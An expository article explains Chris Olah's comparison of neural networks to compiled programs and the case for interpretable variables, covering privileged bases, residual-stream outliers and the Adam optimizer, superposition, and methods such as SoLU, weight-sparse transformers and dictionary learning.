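# Chris Olah's comparison of neural networks with compiled programs: variables, neurons and interpretable bases

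## The essay's comparison and its argument

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine learning, try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs, in terms a person can follow. Chris Olah, who coined the name and later helped start the AI company Anthropic, has for years compared someone who studies a network to an engineer who has a finished program but not its source code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), he drew on this comparison to conclude that finding a network's counterparts of variables, units with meanings of their own, is arguably the field's central task.

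### Programs and networks

Programmers write source code, in which a line such as "price = cost + tax" is fairly easy to read. A compiler translates this into a compiled binary, a file of numerical instructions that a processor executes, and removes most of what helped the human reader, including names and comments. While the program runs, the processor reads from and writes to memory, which is a long row of numbered cells. A variable is a stretch of cells that holds one thing, such as the four cells that hold the price. The binary identifies those cells only by their address. A reverse engineer starts from the binary and tries to recover how the program works. Software tools can turn the instructions back into a readable form ("add the number at this address to the number at that one"), but the engineer usually has to infer what the numbers stand for.

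A neural network is also a procedure that turns numbers into other numbers, for example the brightness values of a picture into a score for each of a thousand possible labels. It works in layers. In the vision networks that Olah studied first, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe them, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer and then applies a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. For a whole layer one can write this as

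a = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers coming in and a is the list going out. The entries of W and b are parameters, or weights. Training fixes them, and they stay the same whatever picture comes in. The entries of a are activations, which the network computes afresh for every input. The architecture is the overall plan: how many layers there are, of what kind, and in what order.

Olah pairs the two vocabularies as follows.

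| Conventional program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

In the last row, a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a car. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and a single neuron is the simplest case. The third row compares the network's architecture to a processor, because parameters don't determine a computation until an architecture specifies how to multiply and add them, just as a binary does nothing without a processor that can execute it.

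The table leaves out source code because nobody ever wrote a readable version of the network. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) pointed out that software engineers go from a goal to source code to a binary, whereas people who train a network go straight from a goal to parameters. The researcher is therefore trying to produce something like source code for the first time rather than recover a lost original.

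### How the comparison developed

The idea is older than the essay. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's terminology, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace it to a 2015 piece in which Olah likened networks to functional programs. A more ambitious version appeared in November 2019, when the safety researcher Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account that Olah called pretty accurate. Hubinger described a kind of reverse compilation that would turn a network into code people could understand, though the code might be as large as the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether such code was supposed to match the network exactly. Gabriel Goh, a colleague of Olah's at OpenAI, answered that exact agreement was nearly impossible. He proposed as a working standard that the interpretable version should be able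 to replace the original with no effect on its final accuracy.

The part of the comparison that matters most for the 2022 argument appeared in Olah's 2020 tutorial slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*. He asked the audience to imagine code in which a column of variables (is_line, is_curve, is_dog and so on) had only question marks for definitions. He then split reverse engineering into two steps, understanding all the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them, and called both "not at all easy". In his view, nobody can understand the weights without first understanding the neurons. His team had by then studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, and estimated that it understood about 3,000 of them quite well.

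*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, February 2021), whose text Olah wrote, states the correspondences outright. Weights are the compiled instructions, and neurons are roughly like the variables or registers (small storage slots inside the processor) that the instructions act on. Feature visualizations, which are images optimised to make a chosen neuron respond strongly, work as automatic variable names. At the end of that year, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) used the comparison to define mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to reverse engineer a network's computations, much as a programmer might turn a complicated binary back into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe call this the field's first explicit definition and note that later ones use similar wording. One example is in Nanda's widely circulated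 glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

The comparison had mostly served as an illustration or a definition until 2022, when Olah gave a reason to think it has consequences.

### From too many inputs to the need for variables

The argument begins with a problem that any attempt to understand a neural network faces. If a small colour picture consists of 30,000 numbers and each can take just ten values, there are 10 to the power of 30,000 possible pictures, and each extra number multiplies the total by ten. Specialists call this the curse of dimensionality, and they usually ask how a network can learn a function over so vast a space from a limited number of examples. Olah asks instead how a person can understand such a function in less than an exponential amount of time.

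Olah says he was once quite invested in trying to understand the network only on the small region that real photographs occupy (the "data manifold"), since almost all possible pictures are meaningless noise. He gave this up because the region still seems to have a great many dimensions. For example, an arbitrary object could enter a photograph from any side of the frame, and each such change is another way to vary the picture while keeping it realistic. This example does not measure the number of dimensions, but the argument does not depend on a precise figure. Thirty independent ways of varying a scene, at ten settings each, already give more combinations than anyone could inspect.

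A researcher can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with only a few inputs, or by asking what matters near one particular input, roughly as saliency maps do when they highlight the pixels that most affected a classification. Both approaches are legitimate, but toy networks are not the systems that people want to understand, and a saliency map made for one photograph does not show how the network will treat a very different one.

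Programs also have too many possible inputs to check one by one, but programmers routinely understand them by reading the code. For example, if x is a 32-bit integer, a table of every result of y = x + 5 would have more than four billion rows, but the instruction itself covers them all. Olah calls code a "non-exponential description" of what a program does. A neural network's parameters are also a finite list, and together with the architecture they determine the output for every possible input. They can serve the same purpose as code if, as Olah notes, somebody can understand them. A finite description can still be too hard to read, so the rest of the argument concerns what would make the parameters readable.

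The obvious worry is that neural networks are too large to understand, since the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions of parameters. Olah answers that a compiled operating system is also very large, and that people are often able to understand such programs eventually. This answers the claim that size alone makes the task impossible, but it gives little reason to expect success on any particular timescale, and researchers still had far to go. In an interview with Rob Wiblin the year before, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit (a set of features and the weights that connect them) researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters is two million times larger.

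He was still optimistic, partly because recurring patterns can save a great deal of work. For example, the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1 come in families whose members respond to the same curve at different angles, so someone who understands one neuron already understands most of what the others do. Daniel Filan was less hopeful in his review of Hubinger's post, because the published work had involved inspecting weights and neurons by hand, which he did not expect to scale. The comparison with operating systems does not show which of them is right about this.

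Even someone with time to read all the parameters would need to know what the neurons represent. Olah illustrates this by returning to y = x + 5. The arithmetic is plain, but a reader who does not know what x and y are cannot tell what the line is for. If x is a patient's age, the line might work out when a follow-up appointment is due; if x is a position in a file, it skips five characters. Similarly, anyone can look up that the connection between two neurons has strength 0.7, but that number is uninformative by itself. If the first neuron responds to wheels and the second to cars, the weight means that wheels count as evidence for a car. Image networks have a separate weight for each relative position, so their weights also carry spatial information. Voss and colleagues show a car neuron whose weights favour windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part.

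Olah acknowledges that x and y get their meaning from how the program's operations use them. But if those operations also depend on the variables for their meaning, it is not obvious where a reader could start. In practice, one can start at the edges of the network, where meanings are already known, and work inwards. The weights of the first layer attach directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so researchers have long been able to look at them as pictures. When an audience member pressed him on this in 2023, Olah said that a feature visualization is only a variable name and that the definition lies in the weights. The weights build the car detector out of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which can in turn be traced back to the input. He added that this is a lot of work.

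The last step of the argument is that understanding a weight requires understanding the activations it connects. A layer may have hundreds or thousands of activations, which together form a point in a very high-dimensional space, so the curse of dimensionality returns inside the network. A program's memory is also a very high-dimensional space, but people can manage it by dividing it into variables and thinking about them one at a time. Reverse engineers have to work out this division as part of their job. Eight consecutive bytes in a binary might be one large number, two smaller ones or eight letters of text, and the engineer has to determine which before asking what any of them means.

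A layer with 100 features, each either present or absent, has 2 to the power of 100 possible states, about a thousand billion billion billion. A reader needs only 100 explanations if each feature means the same thing whatever the others are doing, but would have to examine combinations of features if the meaning of each depended on the state of all the rest. Olah therefore concludes that the ability to break representations into independently understandable parts "seems essential" to the success of mechanistic interpretability.

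This conclusion is conditional. Olah gives a reason to think that people will not understand large networks by reading their parameters unless the activations can be broken into parts in this way, but he does not show that they can be. We can be confident that programs have variables because programmers put them there. Whether networks have something equivalent is an empirical question that the comparison cannot settle, though it can suggest an answer.

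### Networks without intermediate variables

Olah allows one exception, for functions in a program that are so simple that a reader can describe them entirely by their inputs and outputs. Elhage and colleagues had found that something similar is true of some neural networks.

Their subject was the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. It alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers contain "heads" that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron) consist of neurons with activation functions, much like those described above. Elhage and colleagues trained small models with the MLP layers left out. Write E for the matrix that turns tokens into internal vectors and U for the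 matrix that turns internal vectors into scores. With no layers in between, the model is simply the product UE, a table that relates each token to its likely successors. With one attention layer, and leaving aside some technical details such as normalisation, it becomes

T = Id ⊗ UE + Σₕ Aₕ ⊗ UVₕE

where the sum runs over the heads h. The symbol ⊗ joins two separate operations: the factor on its left governs how information moves between positions in the text, and the factor on its right governs what happens to the vector at each position. Id is the identity, meaning that nothing moves. Aₕ is the pattern of attention of head h, and Vₕ is the matrix that determines what the head copies. Since every right-hand factor begins with E and ends with U, each is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The attention pattern depends on a second table of the same kind.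 The internal vectors have dropped out of the description, and with them the need to interpret them.

In the tables that remain, one can look up, for instance, that a head which finds "keep" earlier in the text and "in" at the current position raises the score of "mind". The tables also explain some errors. A head stores separately which earlier token to attend to and which next token to favour, so if it raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors.

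The exception has limits. The output is a linear function of the tokens only if the attention patterns are held fixed, and computing those patterns is nonlinear. The result is also too large to grasp as a whole. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single table has some 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, whose workings are no mystery but whose contents nobody could hold in mind. The most important limit is that the method requires multiplying matrices together, which an activation function between them prevents. This rules out MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the clearest way forward there would require neurons that people can interpret individually, and that they had had limited success finding them. The problem of intermediate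 variables therefore remains for ordinary networks.

### Variables before modules

In a set of questions and answers at the end of the essay, Olah responds to an objection programmers may have, that large programs are usually manageable because they are divided into modules, self-contained parts that one can study without reading everything else. He agrees that modularity makes a program easier to understand, but argues that variables with coherent meanings make understanding possible at all. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but one whose memory did not divide into such variables would be, in his word, "terrifying".

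He hopes that the two can be linked, and points to work on what he and his colleagues call branch specialization. Some networks have layers that split into parallel branches, which cannot exchange information until they rejoin. *Branch Specialization* (2021), by Chelsea Voss and colleagues, reports that related neurons tend to gather in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 neurons that respond to curves and curved shapes are in a branch that contains only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If neurons were assigned to branches at random, the probability of this would be less than one in 10²⁰. This is good evidence of modular structure. It also supports Olah's order of priorities, since researchers had to work out which neurons were curve-related before they could notice that those neurons were in the same branch. Other methods find modules from the pattern of connections alone,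 but the groups of neurons they find still need to be interpreted.

Olah adds that understandable features would themselves be an extreme form of modularity. Once the features at both ends of every connection are known, each parameter describes how one feature affects another, and a reader can interpret the parameters one at a time.

Olah warns readers hoping for a short explanation that they should expect interpretability to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, with no standard procedure to follow. In his 2023 talk, he places the task somewhere between trivial and impossible, and compares it with biology, where nobody concludes that cells can't be understood just because understanding them is difficult. He also leaves open what the separately understandable parts of a network are. Single neurons would be the most convenient, and he thinks that activation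 functions often encourage features to line up with them, but he concedes that many neurons do not have one clear meaning. A network with such neurons would be like a program with a strange memory layout, much harder to reverse engineer but not necessarily impossible.

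## When single neurons can serve as variables: privileged bases

The memory layout of an ordinary program helps people reverse engineer it, because most bytes hold a single thing rather than several unrelated ones. Olah attributes this partly to programmers, who find such layouts easier to think about, and partly to processors, whose instructions act on whole bytes. Nobody plans the layout of a neural network, but the hardware explanation may still apply. Activation functions usually act on each neuron separately, so Olah expects features to line up with neurons. He and his colleagues say that the neurons in a layer with this kind of activation function form a privileged basis.

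### What makes a basis privileged

A basis is a set of axes for describing a layer's activations. With two neurons, the obvious axes are the two neurons' outputs, but axes turned by 45° would describe the same points equally well. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain what makes a basis privileged. Suppose one applies an invertible matrix M to the activations and M⁻¹ to the weights that act on them. If this always yields an identical network, the original axes are not special and the basis is not privileged. Anything that breaks this symmetry, such as an activation function, makes the basis privileged.

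Consider first a purely linear stretch of a network, in which a matrix V directly follows a matrix W. For any rotation R, one can replace W by RW and V by VR⁻¹:

(VR⁻¹)(RW)x = VWx

The output is the same for every input x, although the numbers passed from the first matrix to the second are quite different. A coordinate that tracked one property in the old version may track a mixture of several in the new one, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either version.

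With a ReLU between the matrices, the original network computes V ReLU(Wx) and the altered one computes VR⁻¹ ReLU(RWx). Suppose that Wx = (1, −1) for some input and that R is a 45° rotation. In the original network, ReLU replaces the −1 with zero, giving (1, 0). In the altered network, R first turns (1, −1) into (√2, 0). ReLU doesn't change this vector because it has no negative coordinate, and R⁻¹ rotates it back to (1, −1). V is then applied to a different vector than in the original network, so the output will generally change.

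One can still reorder the neurons along with their weights, or double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it, without changing what the network computes. Neither change mixes neurons, so a single neuron still represents whatever a single neuron represented before. These changes are like moving a variable to another memory address or storing a length in centimetres instead of metres.

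In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether later layers can learn to undo a rotation, which would make the choice of axes hardly matter in practice. Using an image classifier with 92% accuracy, they applied a random rotation to a layer just before its activation function, froze the layer, and retrained everything after it. The later layers could not recover the lost accuracy. When the researchers did this to one layer after another, the network performed about as badly as one whose early layers had never been trained.

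There is also evidence that activation functions cause alignment. They normally act along the neurons' axes, so their effect is hard to separate from other reasons a network might favour those axes. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, therefore built activation functions that act along different directions and tested them in small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. To isolate the effect, Bird chose an optimizer and other components with no preferred axes. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions and did not align with the neurons' axes. This supports Olah's explanation, at least in small networks, though activations can cluster around an axis that has no meaning a person would recognise.

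### From a privileged basis to a readable neuron

A layer can have a privileged basis without its features lining up with its neurons, so a privileged basis alone doesn't make the neurons variables. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, and they describe it as the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents "car" by the direction (0.9, 0.4) and "cat" by (0.4, 0.9). The basis may be privileged because an activation function acts on each neuron separately, but both neurons still respond to both cars and cats.

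Even a neuron that aligns with one feature can respond to others. If the layer represents "car" by (1, 0), "cat" by (0, 1) and "boat" by (0.7, 0.7), the first neuron aligns exactly with "car" but also responds to boats. This can happen when a network represents more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

In a transformer, each MLP neuron has an activation function, so the basis these neurons form is privileged. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to through matrices, and no activation function acts on its individual coordinates. Apart from a detail of normalisation, one could therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to match without changing what the model computes. So there is a theoretical reason to inspect single MLP neurons, but not single coordinates of the stream. In Olah's comparison, the stream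 resembles the memory of a machine whose instructions don't depend on how that memory is divided into bytes.

The stream can still be interpretable without a privileged basis, as Olah's remarks on word embeddings help explain. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and its basis isn't privileged either. Deep learning researchers often call such representations "distributed", and at the end of his essay Olah considers whether interpretable neurons would contradict this. He answers that an embedding might have one direction for singular and plural, another for male and female, and another for small and large. As he understands it, the embedding is distributed because independent aspects of a word have different directions. Rotating the embedding until those directions became its axes would not make it any less distributed.

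For example, let "plural" be the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "large" be (−0.8, 0.6). A word that is both has the embedding (−0.2, 1.4), and neither number represents a single property. But multiplying the embedding by the plural direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives −0.12 + 1.12 = 1, and the same calculation for "large" also gives 1. A reader who knows the directions can recover both properties exactly. Finding the directions is hard because the axes don't indicate where they are. Elhage and colleagues mention one method, which is to subtract the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" to obtain a gender direction.

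### Why the residual stream has special axes after all

Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in practice, although the theory predicts that none will. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers certain coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If features pointed in random directions, a large feature would be spread thinly over all the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers among 1,280 coordinates.

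They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. If every feature has a random direction, the coordinates of an activation vector should roughly follow a bell curve. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same activations, so the extreme values depended on the original axes.

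The researchers then tested possible causes. LayerNorm, the step that rescales activations before each layer, depends slightly on the choice of axes, but the outliers remained when the researchers replaced it with a version that does not. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates, but rotating the finished model barely changed its performance. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers learned as well as the original, while the kurtosis of their streams stayed at about 3. Transformers evidently do not need special axes in the stream, so the axes looked like a side effect of training. The remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the parameters during training, but Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that it was the cause.

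Plain gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error most steeply, which is the same whatever axes we use. But Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient. On the first step, a gradient of (2, 1) becomes a step proportional to (1, 1), which points in a different direction. If we rotated the axes so that this gradient lay along one of them, Adam's step would follow the gradient exactly. Singh (2026) expresses this mathematically in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, noting that squaring each coordinate and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first and then squaring.

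Singh demonstrated the effect inside attention heads, where two matrices influence the attention pattern only through their product. One can rotate both without changing what the model computes. Copies of a transformer that differed only by such a rotation remained equivalent when trained with gradient descent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their matrices differed by 56%.

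Caples and Neuhaus ran the most direct test on the residual stream in 2024. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with a form of gradient descent. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of the activations rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis, but gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same error, so the two runs differed in more than how they treated the axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) makes this less of a concern. It introduces a variant of Adam that does its per-coordinate calculations in a rotated basis, and this variant also nearly eliminated the outliers.

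The result also seems to hold for larger models. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (2025) reports that a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens had no such outliers. Its training used Muon, an optimizer that doesn't depend on axes the way Adam does, but also included two other changes intended to prevent outliers, so the optimizer alone may not explain the result.

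### Do separately trained models share axes?

Outliers show that some coordinates are unusually large, but this is far from showing that those coordinates mean anything. One way to look for meaning is to check whether separately trained networks learn similar axes. They may not, even where activation functions make the basis privileged. Brown and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different random starting points, pairing their neurons as closely as possible. They found that making the networks wider did not make the paired neurons more similar, and in most cases the match was worse than between two untrained networks.

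The most extensive test on the residual streams of language models is by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They ran 12 models from six families on 627 sentences. They matched each coordinate of one model with the coordinate of another model that correlated best with it on some of the sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's activations, which mixes the coordinates but keeps all distances between sentences the same. Correlation ignores scale, so a coordinate can't score well merely by having large values.

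The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the correlation was higher with the models' own axes in every pair of models. Most of the 0.27 evidently doesn't depend on the axes, since choosing the best match among hundreds of arbitrary directions gives nearly the same correlation.

De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. They matched each small volume of the brain's language regions to a single model coordinate. Random rotation reduced the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. They also tested linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The models' own axes outperformed random ones by 0.02 to 0.05 on average, depending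 on the property.

In the comparisons with other models and with linguistic properties, a rotation chosen to fit the target did far better than the existing axes. A single rotation fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks reached correlations of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 on held-out examples. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical", because they are better than arbitrary ones but well short of the best available. They also stress that an axis can carry more information than a random direction without having a single meaning.

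Most of this preference develops during training. Between Pythia models that differed only in random seed, the advantage of the native axes rose from close to zero at the start of training to about 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam could be responsible. If it causes a coordinate of the stream to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons, the coordinate may respond to the same things as those neurons. They have not tested this explanation.

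*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) seems to support the opposite view. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. The copies were trained from different seeds. For pairs of copies, McCann calculated the single rotation R that best maps one copy's activations onto the other's. Tools built to read one copy's activations failed on another but worked well after this rotation. McCann concluded that the copies use bases that differ by a uniformly random rotation.

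Part of the evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which leaves every axis where it is. The average distance was 31.99, and a random rotation should give almost exactly 32. But the distance depends only on the sum of R's diagonal entries, its trace:

‖R − I‖² = 2 × 512 − 2 tr(R)

If two copies had exactly the same axes in a different order, with none in its original place, the diagonal of R would be all zeros and the distance would again be 32. This is the most important case to rule out, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to have their coordinates in the same order. McCann's other main test, on the eigenvalues of R, has the same weakness, because the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are also spread almost evenly around the unit circle.

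The distance from R to the closest reordering of the axes was 29.6. By the same formula, the matched axes had an average overlap of about 0.14, where identical axes would have 1. McCann attributes even this overlap to the search, which would find some agreement in a random matrix too. The result is good evidence that the copies don't share most of their axes. It is much less informative about a slight preference, particularly since a search over reorderings alone misses axes that match with the opposite sign. De Varda and colleagues count those as matches.

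The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. De Varda and colleagues included pairs of 70-million-parameter Pythia models in their analysis of training, and found a small advantage for the native axes there as well. However, their result contradicts McCann's stronger claim that the bases are uniformly random. The axes of the residual stream are mostly arbitrary, but training introduces a slight preference for them.

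Models also seem not to need this preference. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) chose a random basis before training and added a penalty that pushed the earlier layers of a 12-layer transformer to organise their activations along it. The trained models used that basis and performed as well as models trained without the penalty.

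## Neurons with several meanings, and the search for better units

Olah's argument requires units that mean the same thing whatever the rest of the layer is doing, but many neurons don't meet this requirement. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), published the same day as Olah's essay, mentions a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The three inputs might share a property that people have overlooked, but Elhage and colleagues think the network more likely grouped unrelated features together.

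Olah calls this "a really tricky problem", and it affects the weights as much as the neurons. Suppose a weight of 0.7 connects the cat-and-car neuron to one in the next layer that responds to garages. The front of a car is sensible evidence for a garage, but the same weight makes a cat's head count as evidence too, unless other neurons cancel the effect. To find out whether they do, a reader has to consider the whole layer, and the number of combinations is again exponential.

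### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two neurons has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features if their directions are 120° apart:

car = (1, 0), cat = (−0.5, 0.87), boat = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads each of the three features from its direction, using the same calculation as for the word embedding in the previous section, then applies a ReLU to each reading.

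| Features present | Activations | Readings for car, cat, boat | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car and cat | (0.5, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only a car is present, the other two readings are negative and the ReLU removes them, so the result is exactly right. With a car and a cat, the network detects both, but at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and the layer's activations are the same as when none is present. Researchers call these unwanted effects of one feature on another interference.

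Each feature has its own direction, but the first coordinate is 1 for a car and −½ for a cat or a boat, so it responds to all three. Rotating the axes could fix this for the word embedding, but it can't here because there are three features and only two axes.

Whether superposition reduces error depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Superposition then gives an average squared error, summed over the features, of about 0.00015. A network that gave two features an axis each and always guessed the average for the third would have an error of about 0.01, some 65 times larger. If each feature were present half the time, superposition would have the larger error, 0.56 against 0.25.

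In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements on its own. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions. Larger layers can hold many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are, roughly, noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

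These experiments show that superposition can happen and explain when it benefits a network. But they used artificial data, so they can't by themselves show that superposition is the reason a neuron in a real network responds to both cats and cars.

### Training networks that are easier to read

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, one remedy is to train networks that use less of it. The *Softmax Linear Units* paper tried this by changing the activation function in the MLP layers of transformers. The new function, SoLU, relies on the softmax, a formula that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU multiplies each number by its share:

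SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This creates an incentive during training to represent features with single neurons.

On its own, SoLU made models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller, but adding a LayerNorm step after it restored their performance. Evaluators then tested whether the neurons had become easier to interpret. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at the passages that activated it most strongly, without knowing which model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%.

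The extra LayerNorm rescales the activations, which can restore features that SoLU has shrunk. For example, one neuron appeared to respond to the words "left" and "right", but after the LayerNorm many of its weaker activations had nothing to do with either. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure because the evaluators had looked only at strong activations. The experiment did provide some circumstantial evidence for superposition in real language models, since performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm restored them.

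Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more drastic change in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per neuron, a network has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

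The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall error. One circuit determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. A neuron in an early layer detects opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to where the closing mark belongs. The circuit has nine connections, few enough to draw in full.

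Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a mistake. Their model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

Sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Some units in the more complicated circuits are still polysemantic. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found that parts of a circuit can do different jobs once the rest of the model is frozen. A circuit and its model can also behave very differently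 on inputs slightly unlike those used to find the circuit. Some of the simplicity may therefore come from the search for small circuits rather than from the model.

### New variables from dictionary learning

Dictionary learning leaves the network as it is and looks for better units afterwards. It treats a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list, the dictionary:

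h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The directions d stay fixed, while the strengths f vary with the input and are mostly zero. Researchers often find both with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that computes the strengths from h and then rebuilds h from them. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the total strength of the active features, which keeps the number of nonzero terms small. A related tool, the transcoder, uses the same kind of sum to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the example above, a successful dictionary would contain the three directions for car, cat and boat, and each strength would have one meaning although neither neuron does.

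The results depend partly on the researcher's choices, such as the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Researchers also dispute how much dictionaries improve on neurons. Arora and Wu (2026) find that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoders do. Whether learned features are the network's true variables is a further question.

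### Can a weight be read on its own?

Olah expects that a reader who knows the features can interpret the parameters one at a time. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) provide a way to check this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP layer.

The model's parameters connect tokens, features and outputs only indirectly, through a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Finding the connection between any two of them means multiplying the matrices in between. Turner and colleagues call the results virtual weights. Writing them all out turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

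The model has about 16.8 million direct connections, each from one of the 4,096 tokens to a possible next token, but the two matrices that produce them contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each connection separately, and an adjustment that improves one changes others as well. The weights are in superposition, and they would be even if researchers had identified every feature perfectly. Some connections are by-products that do nothing useful or make the model worse. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights.

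The clearest example involves the chemical name ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, though other parts of the model usually outweigh it. The weight connects two known tokens, so an imperfect dictionary can't explain the problem. Someone reading the weight like a line of code would still wrongly conclude that the model had learned to write "INutions".

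To separate useful weights from interference, Turner and colleagues measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. For a weight w that acts directly on output j, this is

effectiveness = ½ w² · E[s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

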